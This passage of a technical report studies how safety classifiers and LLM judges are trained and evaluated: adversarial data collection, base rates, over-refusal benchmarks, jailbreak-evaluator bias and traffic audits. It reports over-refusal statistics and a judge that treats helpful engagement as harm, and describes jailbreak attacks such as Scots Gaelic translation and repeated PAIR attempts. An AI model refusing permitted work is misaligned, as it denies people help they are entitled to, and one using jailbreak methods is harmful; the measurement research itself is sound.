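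Attackers in that study faced a model that never changed, so they could exploit the same weaknesses throughout. In *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit*, Wallace, Williams and colleagues (2021) studied longer collection with a model that kept learning. Their task was natural language inference, in which a model reads a paragraph and decides whether a statement follows from it. One group of workers wrote statements without interacting with a model, a second tried to fool a fixed model, and a third tried to fool a model that the researchers retrained after every round.

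Each group wrote 550 statements per round for 20 rounds, all about the same ten paragraphs. After other workers checked the labels, about 7,000 statements per group remained. Each worker could join only one group, but the researchers do not report assigning workers at random, so differences between the workers might explain part of the result.

For the test, eight researchers wrote 1,000 new statements about the ten paragraphs without trying to fool a model. Training on ordinary data gave the best accuracy for the first four rounds, but that accuracy then levelled off. After 20 rounds, the model trained on data from the third group reached 84.4%. It made 26% fewer errors than the model trained on ordinary data, whose accuracy was therefore about 79%. The model trained on data from the fixed-model group scored between the two.

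The adversarial statements were also harder to label without the paragraph. Wallace and colleagues trained a model to guess the label from the statement alone, and it was right 75.4% of the time on ordinary data and 69.7% on data written against the updated model. Adversarial collection can therefore remove false signals as well as create them, presumably because a model that relies on a false signal is easy to fool with an example where that signal suggests the wrong label.

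These findings fit with those of Kaushik and colleagues, as ordinary data gave better results in the early rounds of both studies. Attackers start with a few weaknesses, so a small set of their examples covers little of the task. They cover more of it over further rounds, especially if retraining stops their earlier attacks from working. The later study also collected far more data per text, with about 700 statements per paragraph compared with only about three questions per passage in the earlier one.

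The two studies' tests differed even more. Wallace and colleagues' test used the same ten paragraphs as the training data, whereas the 12 outside datasets covered new subjects and kinds of text. On two outside inference tests, HANS and MNLI, training on any of the three groups' data led to similar accuracy, no better than the model had before that training. Twenty rounds of attacks improved the model on the material it was trained on, but neither study shows that adversarial data improves transfer to ordinary text from other sources.

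### Offensive messages and hate speech

In *Build it Break it Fix it for Dialogue Safety* (2019), Dinan, Humeau and colleagues made a similar comparison with a classifier for offensive messages, which is much closer to a safety evaluator. One set of 3,000 offensive messages came from crowdworkers who simply wrote something offensive. The other came from workers who had to get their messages past a classifier, which the researchers retrained after each of three rounds. To both sets, the researchers added nine harmless messages for each offensive one, drawn from the same source of friendly small talk between strangers. They also trained every classifier on comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages. The researchers do not say whether they assigned workers at random.

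| Test | Ordinary training data | Adversarial training data |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Adversarial messages, F1 | 41.8 | 67.6 |
| Ordinary offensive messages, F1 | 88.0 | 83.7 |
| Wikipedia comments, F1 | 82.1 | 78.0 |
| Wikipedia comments, precision | 82.2 | 71.4 |
| Wikipedia comments, share of offensive ones caught | 82.0 | 86.1 |

The pattern matches the one in question answering. The classifier trained on adversarial data caught slightly more of the offensive Wikipedia comments but raised almost twice as many false alarms. Its precision on these comments fell with every round, from 78.6% to 73.3% to 71.4%.

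A shortage of suitable harmless examples could explain the extra false alarms. The attackers' messages contained little profanity, since the classifier already caught it, and relied more on negation, figures of speech and knowledge of the world. Small talk about hobbies contains few harmless messages with these features, so the classifier could learn to treat unusual phrasing as a sign of offence. But Dinan and colleagues tuned each classifier's threshold on its own kind of data, so some of the extra false alarms may come from a lower threshold.

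For *Learning from the Worst* (Vidgen, Thrush and colleagues, 2020), twenty trained annotators wrote hateful text that a hate-speech model would miss and harmless text that it would flag. The researchers trained the first model on 468,928 entries from 11 older datasets. Over four rounds, the annotators added 41,255 entries, 54% of them hateful, and the researchers retrained the model between rounds. From the second round on, half of the entries were copies of other entries, edited just enough to reverse the label, for example by replacing "black people" with "the local council".

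Vidgen and colleagues used HateCheck, a set of 3,728 short texts, 31% of them harmless, to test the model that annotators faced in each round. Accuracy rose from 60% for the first model to 95% for the fourth. The second model, trained on the old datasets and the first round of attacks, recognised 91% of the hateful texts but only 67% of the harmless ones, a lower share than the first model, which had no adversarial training. The fourth model recognised 93% of the harmless texts.

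The first round was 65% hateful and had no edited copies, so the early rise in false alarms is what we would expect from selection. The later recovery suggests that the edited copies helped, but the rounds also differed in other ways. In the second round, annotators received a list of known weaknesses to exploit, and Vidgen and colleagues warn that HateCheck tests similar ones. No comparison group wrote the same amount of text without a model.

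The 35-point improvement on the purpose-built test did not appear in a later test on real posts, which were not written to fool a classifier. Di Bonaventura, McGillivray and colleagues (2025), in *Hatevolution*, ran four published classifiers from this project on Reddit posts from 2017 to 2022. F1, averaged over both classes and all six years, was 59.8 for the first classifier and 55.3, 56.4 and 59.2 for the later ones. If the first is the model that annotators attacked in round one, it had no adversarial training. The gap between the first and last is too small to show that the extra data did harm.

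### How much applies to current safety evaluators

Nobody seems to have repeated the randomised comparison with a current guard model. The models in the experiments above had at most a few hundred million parameters, whereas many current guards have several billion. A larger model has learned more about language before safety training, so a narrow training set might harm its performance less. RoBERTa's performance did fall less than BERT's on the outside tests, although the two models are similar in size and differ mainly in the amount of text used to train them. However, the classifiers Fomin built on models with 8 billion or more parameters still lost accuracy on datasets left out of training.

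A recent experiment with images supports the long-run result for larger models. *Dynamic Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Robust Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) used a program to alter images so that a model would answer questions about them wrongly, and improved the attacks over several iterations. Training on the altered images raised the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL's score on one general benchmark by 7.6 points, and generally worked better than training on clean images. No human attackers took part, and the task was unrelated to harm.

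Labels matter more than size here. Question answering has no harmful class, and in the inference study all three groups wrote a fairly even mix of both labels. Attackers therefore had no reason to reserve an unusual style or subject for one label, whereas red-teamers use unusual styles and subjects in harmful examples. The losses on outside data in question answering may understate the risk for safety evaluators, and the long-run gains in inference may not carry over unless someone also writes difficult harmless examples. False alarms rose in the study by Dinan and colleagues, where attackers wrote only offensive messages, but eventually fell on HateCheck in the study by Vidgen and colleagues, where annotators wrote both harmful and harmless examples.

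Current guards lie between these cases. *AprielGuard* (2025) describes a guard model's training data in enough detail to check. Of its 93,048 adversarial samples, 77% are unsafe, compared with 25% of the 234,666 other samples. The odds of an unsafe label in this data are therefore about ten times higher for adversarial samples. But the set also contains 21,076 safe adversarial samples, which give the guard some evidence that attack-like prompts can be safe.

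Other developers still use sources with no safe examples. *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPUDeployable Safety Classification* (2026) includes two attack collections, AdvBench and HarmBench, that were built to contain only harmful samples, and has a rule against labelling those samples safe. It also uses Anthropic's red-teaming data from 2022 and several dialogue datasets, which may supply some of the missing harmless examples.

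A randomised study of guards would need a test set from ordinary traffic, because adversarial tests favour guards trained on adversarial data. *HateDay* (2024) shows how to make such a test set for hate speech. It contains 240,000 labelled tweets, with 20,000 for each of eight languages and four countries, drawn at random from all the tweets posted in a single day.

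## How skewed evaluators distort measured safety

A safety score can refer to any of three quantities. Harm under attack is the share of attacks that lead a model to do harm. Harm in ordinary use is the share of everyday conversations in which the model does harm. The evaluator's accuracy is the share of its verdicts that are right, which describes the evaluator rather than the model. A model can do badly under attack and still do almost no harm in ordinary use, because few users attack it. An inaccurate evaluator can distort measurements of both kinds of harm.

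| Score | What testers count | What it estimates |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Attack success rate | attacks after which a judge labels the reply harmful | harm under those attacks, plus the judge's errors |
| Refusal rate on harmful prompts | refusals | harm under attack, but only if every other reply is harmful |
| Over-refusal rate | refusals of harmless prompts | lost usefulness, which is none of the three |
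| Flag rate in live traffic | conversations that a guard flags | harm in ordinary use, plus the guard's errors |
| Accuracy or F1 on a benchmark | verdicts compared with labels | the evaluator's accuracy on that benchmark's mix of cases |

### Precision and the base rate

Suppose an evaluator catches 95% of harmful cases and wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones. On a benchmark of 1,000 cases, half of them harmful, it flags 475 harmful cases and 25 harmless ones, so its precision (the share of flagged cases that are harmful) is 95%. If it then screens 100,000 real conversations, of which 0.5% are harmful, it flags 475 of the 500 harmful ones and 4,975 of the 99,500 harmless ones. Its precision falls to 475 out of 5,450, or 8.7%, although its error rates are the same.

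*A tutorial in estimating the prevalence of disease in humans and animals* gives the general formula, here in the terms of safety evaluation:

precision = (sensitivity × base rate) / [sensitivity × base rate + false positive rate × (1 − base rate)]

A base rate of 0.5% is high for a single kind of harm. Markov and colleagues found that 0.04% of prompts in OpenAI's traffic involved self-harm. At that rate, the same evaluator's precision would be 0.8%.

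Rare harm also distorts attack success rates, as *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) shows. The paper compared six evaluators on 330 replies to attacks, none of them refusals. Human labelers judged 73 of the attacks successful. The evaluator from the JailbreakBench benchmark had an accuracy of 85.5%, compared with 78% for flagging nothing, and a precision of 64.7%. The published figures imply that it flagged 85 replies, 30 of them wrongly, and missed 18 successful attacks.

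These errors largely cancelled out, so the evaluator's attack success rate of 26% was close to the true 22%. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) warns against relying on such a match, because the evaluator and the human labels can still disagree about individual replies. The match would also disappear with a safer model, because false positives inflate the measured rate most when few replies are harmful. If only 1% of replies were harmful and the evaluator's error rates stayed the same, it would report an attack success rate of 12%.

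### Correcting the flag rate

In the traffic example, the evaluator flags 5.45% of conversations when only 0.5% are harmful. Epidemiologists have the same problem with imperfect medical tests, and they often use a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978. Flags come from harmful cases that the evaluator catches and harmless cases that it gets wrong:

flag rate = sensitivity × prevalence + false positive rate × (1 − prevalence)

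Prevalence here means the true share of harmful cases. Solving for it gives the Rogan-Gladen estimate:

prevalence = (flag rate − false positive rate) / (sensitivity − false positive rate)

With the figures above, this gives (5.45% − 5%) / (95% − 5%) = 0.5%, which is correct. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* notes that the formula fails when sensitivity equals the false positive rate, because a flag then carries no information. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives the same formula for language models used as judges.

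The correction is unreliable when harm is rare. Suppose testers measured the 5% false positive rate on a benchmark, but the rate on real traffic is 4.5%. The evaluator will flag 4.95% of conversations, and the corrected estimate of the harmful share will be (4.95% − 5%) / 90%, or about −0.05%, which is impossible. If the rate on real traffic is 6%, the estimate is 1.6%, more than three times the true share. An error of half a point in the false positive rate moves the estimate by about 0.55 points, which is more than the true share itself.

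Chance alone can produce an error of that size. If testers estimate a 5% false positive rate from 1,000 harmless examples, the estimate has a standard error of about 0.7 percentage points. They would need roughly 59,000 labelled harmless examples to reduce the resulting error in the prevalence estimate to 0.1 points.

A larger sample does not help if it comes from the wrong population. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) allows the share of positive cases to differ between the data used to measure the judge's errors and the data it later judges, but assumes that the judge behaves the same way on cases with the same true label in both datasets. That assumption holds if selection depends on the label alone, but it fails for red-teaming data because the harmless examples there are mostly refusals, while harmless conversations in ordinary use are mostly answers.

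If the correction used the false positive rate that the invented rule "engaged means unsafe" has on the red-team set, it would put the prevalence of harm in the population at about 97%, when the true figure is 0.2%. According to *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist methods for prevalence estimation under misclassification*, the correction requires unbiased estimates of a test's accuracy for the given application. For a guard, that means measuring its errors on the traffic it screens.

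### How refusing can look safest

A judge that penalises engagement distorts comparisons between models as well as estimates of the overall level of harm. Suppose three hypothetical models each respond to 1,000 prompts on sensitive subjects, and the judge flags 95% of harmful replies, 20% of harmless answers and 1% of refusals.

| Model | Harmful replies | Harmless answers | Refusals | True harm | Measured harm |
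| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Refuses everything | 0 | 0 | 1,000 | 0% | 1.0% |
| Answers carefully | 0 | 700 | 300 | 0% | 14.3% |
| Usually refuses, sometimes does harm | 60 | 40 | 900 | 6% | 7.4% |

An accurate judge would also give the model that refuses everything a perfect score, unless it counted failing to help as harm. But it would give the careful model a perfect score too, whereas this judge ranks the careful model last, behind a model that does harm in 6% of its replies.

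*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) distinguishes between measuring the judge's error rates once for all models and measuring them separately for each model. With shared rates, the Rogan-Gladen correction cannot repair the ranking, because it applies the same straight-line formula to every score and so leaves their order unchanged. Error rates pooled over the three models would give corrected figures of 9.5% for the careful model and 1.8% for the one that sometimes does harm. With separate rates, the correction would recover the true figure for the careful model, but testers would have to label a sample of each model's replies.

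Testing for over-refusal alongside safety can expose a model that gets a good safety score by refusing too readily. The best-known figure on how over-refusal and safety are related comes from *OR-Bench* (Cui, Chiang and colleagues, 2024). Its prompts were made by having a language model write harmful prompts and then rewrite them as harmless ones that might still provoke a refusal. Three other models voted on whether each result was safe. The benchmark has 80,000 supposedly harmless prompts, including a hard subset of about 1,000, and 600 harmful prompts.

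Across 32 models, the Spearman correlation between refusing the harmful prompts and refusing the hard harmless ones was 0.89, where 1 would mean that both rank the models identically. Cui and colleagues conclude that most models trade more over-refusal for more safety. Across successive versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, for example, the share of hard harmless prompts refused fell from 57% to 13%, but the last version refused only 62% of the harmful ones.

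Both axes of that comparison count refusals, so a general tendency to refuse would produce a high correlation even if nobody measured harm. The hard subset also exaggerates over-refusal, because Cui and colleagues selected prompts that several leading models had refused. They acknowledge this and call the full set a better guide to normal use. Llama 3 8B refused 69% of the hard prompts, but a later audit that was not limited to those prompts found that it refused about 11% of OR-Bench's harmless prompts. Even the full set consists of prompts designed to provoke refusals, so neither rate measures how often ordinary users encounter refusals.

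Some of the hard prompts may also be harmful. Cui and colleagues calculate that if 10% of the rewritten prompts were harmful before the vote, 1.8% of those that passed would be. In a set of 80,000, that is more than 1,400 prompts, which is more than the whole hard subset contains. The true share is lower, they say, but choosing prompts that models refuse will tend to pick out whatever harmful ones remain. Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025) make a related criticism in *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*. Their example of a prompt too ambiguous for a fair test asks for an email that resembles a phishing attempt, supposedly to learn the warning signs.

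Deniz, Boshmaf and Khalil (2026) tested 24 models on fresh prompts in *SSP-Bench* and also report a strong link between safety and over-refusal. Their published scores for 14 of the models imply a Spearman correlation of about 0.78. Gemini 3 answered every harmless prompt but handled only 55.5% of the harmful ones safely. Claude 3.5 handled 99.3% of the harmful prompts safely but refused 32% of the harmless ones. A model can still do well on both, as GPT-5 scored 96.9% on safety and answered 92.8% of the harmless prompts.

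The later audit appears to contradict this. In *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) tested 21 open-weight models and found almost no correlation (−0.03) between refusing harmless prompts and giving harmful replies to harmful ones, so they concluded that the two are effectively independent. Their measure of harm is better suited to the question, because a model can answer a harmful prompt without giving a harmful reply. But in their published OR-Bench scores, the result depends on one model, Airavata 7B, which refused 41% of the harmless prompts and still gave harmful replies to 12% of the harmful ones. Without it, the correlation is about −0.40, so among the other models, those that refused more harmless prompts tended to give fewer harmful replies.

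Averaging different tests can hide such patterns. Deniz and colleagues examined a leaderboard whose safety score combines nine tests. Seven measure whether a model refuses harmful prompts, and two use classifiers to check its output for harmful language. They compared rankings using Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones. The combined score had a tau of −0.02 with the ranking on fresh prompts, while the seven refusal tests alone had a tau of 0.67. Another leaderboard, HELM Safety, includes a test of over-refusal in its safety average, and scores on that test were negatively correlated with safety on the fresh prompts.

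### Overstated attack success

The engagement penalty makes careful models look dangerous. It also makes attacks look more effective than they are, because a judge that equates answering with harm counts an attack as successful even when the answer is useless to the attacker.

Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, began with a published claim that translating requests into Scots Gaelic broke GPT-4's safeguards 43% of the time. When they tried to reproduce the result, GPT-4 usually gave empty or incoherent replies. One reply to a question about explosives contained nothing anyone could act on.

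To see whether such exaggeration was common, they compared automated evaluators with people. Five annotators rated replies to 60 forbidden requests, sent to four models with 17 kinds of attack. The researchers took the median rating for each of 1,361 replies and rescaled it so that 0 meant harmless and 1 meant a fully successful attack. In the table, bias is the evaluator's average score minus the human average, and the last column is the Spearman correlation between the evaluator's ranking of the attacks on GPT-3.5 Turbo and the human ranking.

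| Evaluator | Bias | Agreement on ranking |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Search for refusal phrases | +0.48 | −0.39 |
| Prompt asking whether the model refused | +0.35 | −0.29 |
| PICT | +0.23 | 0.10 |
| GPT-4 Judge | +0.21 | 0.16 |
| PAIR's judge | +0.15 | 0.25 |
| OpenAI moderation tool | −0.16 | −0.10 |
| HarmBench classifier | +0.01 | 0.82 |
| StrongREJECT, rubric version | +0.01 | 0.85 |
| StrongREJECT, fine-tuned version | −0.02 | 0.90 |

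The two evaluators that checked only for refusals overstated attack success the most. They also tended to reverse the human ranking of attacks, so a researcher who relied on them would have chosen the worse ones.

Souly and colleagues traced much of this to an unexpected side effect: attacks that overcome a model's refusals often make it less capable. They tested this with Dolphin, a model trained to comply with any request, so that differences between attacks could not come from the model refusing. The attacks that were best at getting other models to respond tended to make Dolphin's answers less useful. They also tended to lower GPT-4o's score on harmless multiple-choice questions. An evaluator that checks only for refusal cannot detect this loss of capability.

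Their own evaluator gives a refusal zero and scores any other reply by how specific and convincing it is:

score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2

Here "refused" is 0 or 1, and the other two ratings run from 0 to 1. The score measures how useful a reply is to an attacker, so it suits requests for dangerous instructions better than requests for, say, insults.

The study is only indirect evidence about training data. Most of the evaluators that exaggerated were either a list of phrases or general-purpose models following a prompt, and their errors came from how someone had defined success. HarmBench's classifier, which its developers trained for the task, was almost unbiased. The table shows how large the error is when an evaluator equates not refusing with harm, whatever the source of that rule.

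Beyer and colleagues note that attacks which query a model many times benefit from the judge's false positives on every try. PAIR, an attack in which one model keeps revising a prompt, can make up to 60 attempts per request. If the target model never does harm, the judge has a 5% false positive rate with independent errors, and the attack stops at the first apparent success, the chance of at least one false positive in 60 attempts is 1 − 0.95⁶⁰, or 95%. Even a 1% false positive rate would give a measured attack success rate of 45%. Errors on similar replies are probably correlated, which would lower these figures, but testers should still check apparent successes by hand.

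Fixed collections of attacks have a different weakness, which is that they don't adapt to the model being tested. According to AIMS's *Anthropic Red Team*, a catalogue page from a Stanford lab, the HELM Safety leaderboard reuses 995 items from Anthropic's red-teaming transcripts as a standing test, with results for 81 models. The crowdworkers studied by Ganguli and colleagues chose each message in response to what an assistant from 2022 had just written. Replaying those messages to a newer model therefore estimates harm only under one old set of attacks, which never represented ordinary use.

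AIMS lists the test as saturated, meaning scores are too high to separate models well. When scores are that high, the judge's errors can outnumber the model's harmful replies. If a model gave harmful replies to 1% of the 995 items, a judge with 95% sensitivity and a 5% false positive rate would flag nine or ten harmful replies and about 49 harmless ones.

### Where judges disagree

A judge's false positive rate varies with the model and the attack that produced the replies. Beyer and colleagues used two popular judges, the HarmBench classifier and StrongREJECT's fine-tuned version, to rate about 5.3 million replies. The resulting attack success rates differed by up to 25% for particular attacks and up to 24% across models. The gap varied even among four models derived from the same Mistral 7B. Comparing models with only one of these judges could therefore favour a model because of how it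 phrases its replies.

In the audit by Al Hasan and Biswas, two judges, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5 32B, sorted replies into refusals, safe answers and unsafe answers. The judges agreed closely on over-refusal rates (correlation 0.990) but much less on rates of harmful compliance (0.356). For Llama 3.1 8B, one judge put harmful compliance at 0.11% and the other at 1.12%. They disagreed most about replies with partial disclaimers, indirect help or a cautionary preface.

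Refusals are easier to agree on, probably because a judge can usually recognise one from its wording. Many of the models also rarely gave harmful replies, so small differences in the judges' standards could reorder them, which may explain part of the contrast. One of the researchers inspected 50 disagreements and agreed with the Llama judge in 47 and the Qwen judge in 41. The judges cannot both have been right that often if their labels differed in all 50 cases, so the researcher must have counted agreement more loosely. The check therefore does little to show which judge was better.

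Judges also disagree about what safety means. In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026) had six judges evaluate replies to two groups of requests. One group asked for automated decisions or advice in regulated fields such as finance, and the other concerned violence, self-harm and crime. The researchers measured agreement among the judges with Krippendorff's alpha, which has the same reference points as kappa.

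| Criterion (English replies) | Advice and decisions | Violence and crime |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Is the reply safe? | −0.04 | 0.60 |
| Does it refuse? | 0.40 | 0.90 |

Pairs of judges agreed on whether advice was safe 74% of the time, which is no more than chance would produce given how often each judge said "safe". Claude Haiku 4.5 marked most of the advice unsafe because, it said, a language model should not give advice of that kind. Other judges marked most of it safe. Haiku was treating engagement as harm, but some regulators might share its reasoning. Settling this kind of disagreement requires a decision about the standard, which better training data would not provide.

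Some evidence suggests that the choice of judge has little effect on safety rankings. When Deniz and colleagues rescored their safety results with a second judge, the two rankings had a Kendall's tau of 0.86, and no model moved by more than two places. However, their models' safety scores ranged from 52% to 99%, so the judges could differ a good deal without changing the order. In the audit by Al Hasan and Biswas, many harm rates were below 1%, where the judges' errors matter most. Agreement between judges also cannot reveal a fault they share, such as penalizing harmless answers.

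*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* points out that evidence for the original StrongREJECT evaluator does not automatically apply when someone replaces the language model inside it. Mu made this kind of replacement, running five of the six evaluators on the same uncensored Qwen model. This made the comparison between methods fairer, but the results do not show how accurate each evaluator is as its developers released it.

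### Auditing real traffic

To estimate how much harm occurs in ordinary use, an operator can sample real conversations at random, with a known chance of selecting each one, and have people label them. The guard can help set these chances, as long as none is zero. The operator then weights each labelled conversation by the inverse of its chance of selection.

Suppose the evaluator from the start of this section screens a million conversations, 5,000 of them harmful. It flags 54,500, including 4,750 of the harmful ones, and misses 250. Auditors label 1,000 flagged conversations and 4,000 unflagged ones, all drawn at random within their group. They should find about 87 harmful conversations in the flagged sample and one in the unflagged sample. Each flagged conversation in the sample stands for 54.5 others like it, and each unflagged one for about 236:

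87 × 54.5 + 1 × 236 ≈ 4,980 harmful conversations, or 0.5%

The standard error is about 0.05 points, half that of a simple random sample of 5,000 conversations. Unlike the Rogan-Gladen correction, this estimate does not assume any error rates for the guard. A worse guard would increase the standard error but would not bias the estimate. The audit also measures the guard's precision directly. It gives only a rough figure for the guard's misses, because the sample is expected to contain just one, so the figure could easily be zero or double the true value.

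Epidemiologists face the same choice between convenient data and designed samples. *From case counts to probability sampling* (2026) simulates pandemic surveillance with both kinds of data, and notes that even in this setting the Rogan-Gladen estimate depends on a test's characteristics staying constant.

An audit is most vulnerable to errors in its human labels. If annotators wrongly marked 0.5% of harmless conversations as harmful, they would add about 20 false cases to the unflagged sample. Each false case would count as 236 conversations, so the estimated prevalence would roughly double. Auditors therefore need to recheck every unflagged conversation that was labeled harmful, which takes little work because there are so few.

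*Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024), a study from Anthropic, covers part of this. It describes a system that uses language models to summarise conversations and group them by topic, so that analysts can study patterns without reading users' messages. To examine Anthropic's safety classifiers, the researchers randomly sampled conversations from Claude.ai and had Claude 3.5 Sonnet rate each one from 1 to 5 for how concerning it was. They then compared each topic group's average rating with the share of its conversations that the classifiers had flagged.

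The two measures had a correlation of 0.71 across groups, and the classifiers might be wrong where the measures disagreed. Groups with many flags but low concern were probably false positives, including requests for help with CVs and job applications, programming questions related to security or networking, and the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons creatures. Tamkin and colleagues suggest that CVs triggered the classifiers because they contain so much personal information, which also appears in attempts to track people. The other two groups share vocabulary with hacking and violence, which fits the evidence on attack wording.

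When a group of conversations raised high concern but received few flags, the classifiers had probably missed some of them. The classifiers often overlooked translations of sexually explicit material. They flagged 60% of conversations in a group about writing an uncensored novel with extreme sexual and violent content, and 31% in a group about unrestricted role-play on sensitive themes. A missed conversation did not necessarily contain a harmful reply, because Claude may have refused.

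Random sampling found the job applications and the games because they are common in real use, whereas a red-team test would probably have missed them. The study does not estimate the classifiers' false positive rate or the prevalence of harm. It also treats Claude's ratings as correct, so it would miss any mistake that Claude and the classifiers both make. Having people label a random sample from each group would address both problems, but they would have to read private conversations, which the system was built to avoid.

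Clio also detects only patterns that recur across many conversations. Tamkin and colleagues warn that it can miss a single case of extreme misuse, and a random sample of a few thousand conversations would almost certainly not include one. Estimating how a model behaves in such cases still requires someone to attack the model.

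## Reweighting the data and moving the threshold

Developers who fill their training data with attacks can try to correct for the selection afterwards by changing the classifier's intercept, the weight of each training example, or the score at which the classifier flags something.

### Correcting the intercept

King and Zeng (2001), in *Logistic Regression in Rare Events Data*, are the usual reference for the case-control correction to the intercept. Let τ be the share of harmful cases in the population and ȳ their share in the training set:

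corrected log-odds = fitted log-odds − ln[((1 − τ) / τ) × (ȳ / (1 − ȳ))]

For the invented set of 10,000 red-team replies, the constant is ln 269, or about 5.6, so the correction lowers a classifier's estimate of a 50% risk of harm to about 0.4%. The correction works only if selection depended on the label alone. Here it didn't, so the corrected risk for engaging replies is still twelve times too high.

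τ has to come from outside the training data, for example from an audit of real traffic. Zelig, a statistics package that implements the correction, also accepts lower and upper bounds on τ. If a team knew only that τ lay between 0.1% and 0.4%, the corrected risk for an engaging reply would lie between 1.3% and 5%.

The correction moves every score by the same amount, so it never changes which of two replies scores higher. A harmless answer that was scored as worse than a refusal is still scored as worse afterward. Subtracting 5.6 from all of a guard model's scores is the same as raising its threshold by 5.6. The correction has no effect on a preference model, because only the differences between its scores matter.

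Changing the mix of training examples can have a similar effect. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* argues that the balance of positive and negative examples makes little difference to standard Bayesian classifiers, but this balance did affect Qwen3Guard, a fine-tuned language model. To find "controversial" cases, the Qwen team split the training data in half. They trained two models on the first half, one with extra safe examples and one with extra unsafe ones, and looked for examples in the second half on which the models disagreed. Then they swapped the halves and repeated the process.

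The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* calls the model trained with extra safe examples "Strict" and states that it tends to predict "unsafe". This contradicts the report's finding that extra safe examples make a model more permissive, so the report probably swapped the names of its two models. The swap would not affect which examples count as controversial, because that depends only on whether the two models disagree.

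This method finds cases where the classifier is unsure, but not cases where selection has made it confidently wrong. In the worked example, the estimated risk for a harmless answer is 87.5%. Doubling the number of safe examples would lower it to 78% and doubling the number of unsafe ones would raise it to 93%, so both models would label the answer unsafe.

### Importance weights

An importance weight corrects for selection on features and label together. It is the ratio of an example's probability in the population to its probability in the training set:

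w(x, y) = P_population(x, y) / P_training(x, y)

During training, the developer multiplies each example's loss (the penalty for a wrong or uncertain prediction) by its weight. On average, the weighted loss equals the loss on the population. For the table of 10,000 replies, the weights are:

| | Share of population | Share of red-team set | Weight |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Engages, harmless | 96.8% | 5% | 19.4 |
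| Engages, harmful | 0.2% | 35% | 0.006 |
| Refuses | 3% | 60% | 0.05 |

Zelig offers weighting by the label alone as an alternative to changing the intercept. This would give every harmless reply a weight of 1.5, which is about 30 times the correct weight for a refusal and about a thirteenth of the correct weight for a harmless answer.

Large weights are costly because a few examples then determine the result. Statisticians measure this with the effective sample size, the number of equally weighted examples that would give about the same precision:

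effective sample size = (sum of weights)² / (sum of squared weights)

The effective sample size here is 10,000² / 187,420, or about 534. If the developer instead discarded replies until the mix matched the population, about 516 would remain: all 500 harmless answers, about 15 refusals and one harmful reply.

The figure overstates the loss for recognising harm, since all 3,500 harmful replies have the same weight and remain just as informative. A developer could keep them at full weight, reweight only the harmless replies, and correct the intercept afterwards. The 6,500 harmless replies would still have an effective sample size of only about 531, because only 500 of them are harmless answers. Another 500 harmless answers would roughly double the effective sample size of the whole set, while thousands of extra attacks would barely change it.

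Heavy weights also magnify labelling errors. Suppose annotators mislabelled 35 of the harmful replies (1%) as harmless. These would receive a weight of about 18 each, 633 in total, while the 3,465 correctly labelled harmful replies would have a total weight of 20. A classifier that fitted the weighted data perfectly would then assign a plainly harmful reply a risk of about 3%.

Now suppose the red-team set contains no harmless answers at all. Their weight would be 96.8% divided by zero, which is undefined, and there would be no example to apply it to. Whatever weight *w* the developer gives the 3,500 harmful replies, the estimated risk for a reply that engages is

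3,500*w* / (3,500*w* + 0) = 100%

Weighting the refusals cannot change this either, because refusals do not engage with the request. With five harmless answers, a correction would be possible in principle, but each would need a weight of 1,936 and the effective sample size would be about five. Importance weighting therefore requires that every kind of example in the population can also occur in the training set. The training set for Akhi's prompt injection detector did not meet this condition, because every encoded prompt in it was an attack. A language model may have learned in earlier training that encoded text can be harmless, but reweighting the attacks cannot teach it that.

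Real data is also harder to weight than the table suggests. The weights come from the population column, which a developer would have to estimate by labelling a random sample of traffic. They are also accurate only if the 500 harmless answers are typical of the other 96,800. In a real red-team set, those 500 would mostly be replies to failed attacks, and multiplying them by 19.4 would not make them representative of answers to students' questions. Dividing the data more finely, by topic and type of user, would help until some groups had no examples.

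### Why weights can lose their effect

Even correct weights may have little effect on a large neural network. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, trained a network to tell cats from dogs using 5,000 images of each. They varied the relative weight of the two classes from 256:1 to 1:256. Early in training, the weights strongly affected how many test images the network labelled as dogs. After 1,000 passes through the data, most weights gave results indistinguishable from those of unweighted training.

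The same thing happened when they fine-tuned the language model BERT to recognise paraphrases, though the models trained with the most extreme weights took more than 100 passes through the data to settle. Developers usually fine-tune BERT for three or four passes.

Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, explain this for a linear classifier that can separate the two classes perfectly. Once every training example is on the correct side of the boundary, further training makes the scores more extreme and moves the boundary towards the position with the widest gap to the nearest examples. Giving an example a weight of five is like including five copies of it, which does not change which examples are nearest, so the weights affect only how quickly the boundary reaches that position. This can take very long, because their bound on the remaining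 distance shrinks in proportion to 1/log *t*, where *t* is the number of training steps, so halving the bound means squaring the number of steps. If no boundary separates the classes, the weights keep some of their effect however long training lasts.

Others traced the problem to the loss function. Wang, Chatterji and colleagues (2021), in *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?*, argue that weights fade because the usual loss, cross-entropy, falls exponentially as an example's margin *z* grows. (The margin is how far the score lies on the correct side of the boundary.) With an exponential loss, a weight *w* has the same effect as a smaller margin:

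w × e^(−z) = e^(−(z − ln w))

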